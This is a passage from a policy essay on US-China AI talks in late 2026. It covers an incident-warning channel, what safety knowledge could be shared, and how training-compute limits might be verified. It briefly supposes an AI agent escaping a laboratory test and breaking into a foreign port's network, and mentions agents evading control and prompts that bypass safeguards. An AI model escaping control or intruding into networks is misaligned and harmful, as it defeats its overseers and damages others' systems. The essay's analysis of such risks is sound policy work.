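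The lists leave important details of the channel open. Stan notes that the White House doesn't define "incident". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Before the summit, American negotiators had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, a standard that would leave each government to decide what counts as a threat.

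### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent described the American aims most fully in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times. The dialogue was also meant to prevent misunderstandings. He warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. Six days later, the Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

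Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for both countries to "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xinhua's account does not mention military decisions.

The claim about military decisions comes from a television interview Bessent gave the next day. He described the understanding in two ways, saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would require human involvement when a drone chooses a single target, but the second could leave that choice to a machine as long as a person had ordered the operation.

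VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement. Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. On the same day, however, China, Russia and the United States declared in writing that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

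| Subject | Where it appears | What is known by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular AI dialogue | Both governments' lists of September | One session in September, another planned for 27 November |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments' lists of September | No published definition of an incident |
| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent's speech of 10 November | An American expectation |
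| AI under human control | Chinese account of 19 November | A general call by Xi |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent's interview of 20 November | No published text |

None of these is a treaty, and neither government has published a signed agreement on AI. United Daily News gave 27 November as the date of the next dialogue, but it isn't clear whether the meeting took place. Trade officials have moved faster. The new Board of Trade met by video on 13 November, and its agriculture group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). Farm sales are easier to negotiate than AI because both sides can measure them and neither fears that selling crops will make it lose a war.

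### Warnings that give little away

An incident channel can be useful even if neither side trusts the other. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at an American laboratory and breaks into the network of a Chinese port. The port's operators see an attack from American servers. Washington could tell Beijing when the agent escaped, which internet addresses it is using, which machines it has reached and whether the laboratory has stopped it. This information would not help a Chinese laboratory train a better model, but it would let Chinese engineers block those addresses and check the affected machines.

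Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate. A warning would be more convincing, though still not proof, if it arrived before the port noticed anything and included details a real attacker would hide. But a laboratory has to notice the escape before anyone can send a warning, and OpenAI took a week to discover what its agents had done to Hugging Face.

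The governments also need to agree on when to call. An American-Soviet agreement of 1971 required each country to notify the other at once of an accident that could lead to a nuclear detonation. Such an event is much easier to recognise than an "AI incident". Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same article, asks whether the term would include a stolen model, an AI-assisted intrusion or a market crash. Reporting a stolen model would be awkward, because Washington would be telling its main suspect that it had discovered the theft. It would be better to start with incidents in which an AI agent acts outside its developer's control on the other country's networks.

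Calls between the two governments also need someone to answer them. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Technical staff on duty around the clock would answer more reliably than ministers, provided they were allowed to reply without waiting for political approval.

### Sharing safety knowledge

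Safety knowledge is harder to share than warnings because some of it also makes models more capable or attacks easier.

| Information | Benefit to the other country | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|
| How to run, record and report a safety test | More reliable tests | Very little |
| A description of how a model evaded control | Developers can look for the same behaviour | Some idea of what the model can do |
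| The questions in a test for biological or cyber risks | Comparable results | Dangerous knowledge, and a way to train for the test |
| A prompt that bypasses safeguards | Developers can repair similar weaknesses | A tool for misusing models that are still exposed |
| An unrepaired software flaw | Defenders can protect themselves | A way into other countries' networks |
| Training code or weights | Outsiders can examine the model fully | Much of the leader's advantage |

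The two governments could begin with the first two rows, for example by agreeing that a test for cyber risks should give a model the same tools a real attacker would have and enough attempts to find rare successes. Each government could then write its own questions and would not have to reveal its scores. Keeping scores private could help because, in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, competitors often take more risks when they know a rival's capability.

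Unpatched software flaws need particular care. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of them, so telling a Chinese software maker could also inform the state. An American laboratory could report a flaw to the product's maker and describe it through the channel only after most users had installed the patch. This would protect Chinese users later than others, which Beijing might resent if the product were widely used in China.

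Methods for making models safer fall in between. Sharing software that detects dangerous requests, for example, can show an attacker which requests it misses. The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons in the 1960s. It let the Soviet Union know that American weapons had electronic locks, hoping the Soviets would fit their own, but did not have to hand over the designs. Laboratories could likewise say that a kind of monitoring had worked and describe its general principle without sharing the code.

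Such exchanges can therefore give away little capability if they stay narrow. But they would not give either side much confidence about the other's best models, because each could withhold its models' worst failures.

### Checking agreed limits

Kyle Chan of Brookings considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The question of which limits the two countries could check still matters, because an unverified limit would favour whichever country broke it.

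Limits on large training runs are among the easiest. Suppose the two countries agreed that no run may exceed 10²⁷ operations. At the speed per chip assumed for the imaginary Alder, finishing such a run in 100 days would take

10²⁷ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 289,000 chips.

If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the site would draw about 400 megawatts. Satellites could spot the buildings and the power supply, and inspectors could visit them. A cheater could divide the chips among ten sites of 40 megawatts each, which would be harder to spot, but the sites would need fast connections between them that inspectors could look for.

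The limit would also become less effective over time. If better methods halve the compute needed every eight months, after 16 months a developer could get the same result with a quarter of the operations, using about 72,000 chips and 100 megawatts. The countries would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would bring more ordinary data centres under inspection.

Inspectors also need to know what the declared chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed a method in 2023. During training, the laboratory regularly saves a copy of the weights and gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy, a short number that reveals nothing about the weights but changes if anyone alters them. Later the inspectors choose some intervals at random, and the laboratory repeats that part of the training on machines both sides have checked. If the laboratory had falsified 5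 per cent of the intervals and the inspectors tested 50, they would catch it with a probability of

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92 per cent.

The machines would need to show inspectors only whether the results matched, or the inspection would expose the laboratory's methods. The check also would not detect work on chips that the laboratory never declared.

Controls built into chips could help find those, but China's internet regulator treated even the possibility of tracking in Nvidia's chips as a security risk. Beijing is unlikely to accept an American mechanism inside its data centres, and Washington would not trust a Chinese one. Power meters and on-site inspections are cruder, but both sides can understand how they work.

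The understanding on military decisions would be the hardest to verify. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says China's army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its opponents, and warns that commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations. For example, an officer who had to approve 200 proposed targets an hour would have 18 seconds for each, but every approval would still be recorded as a human decision. An inspector could detect this reliance only by watching the command system in a realistic exercise, which neither army is likely to let the other do.
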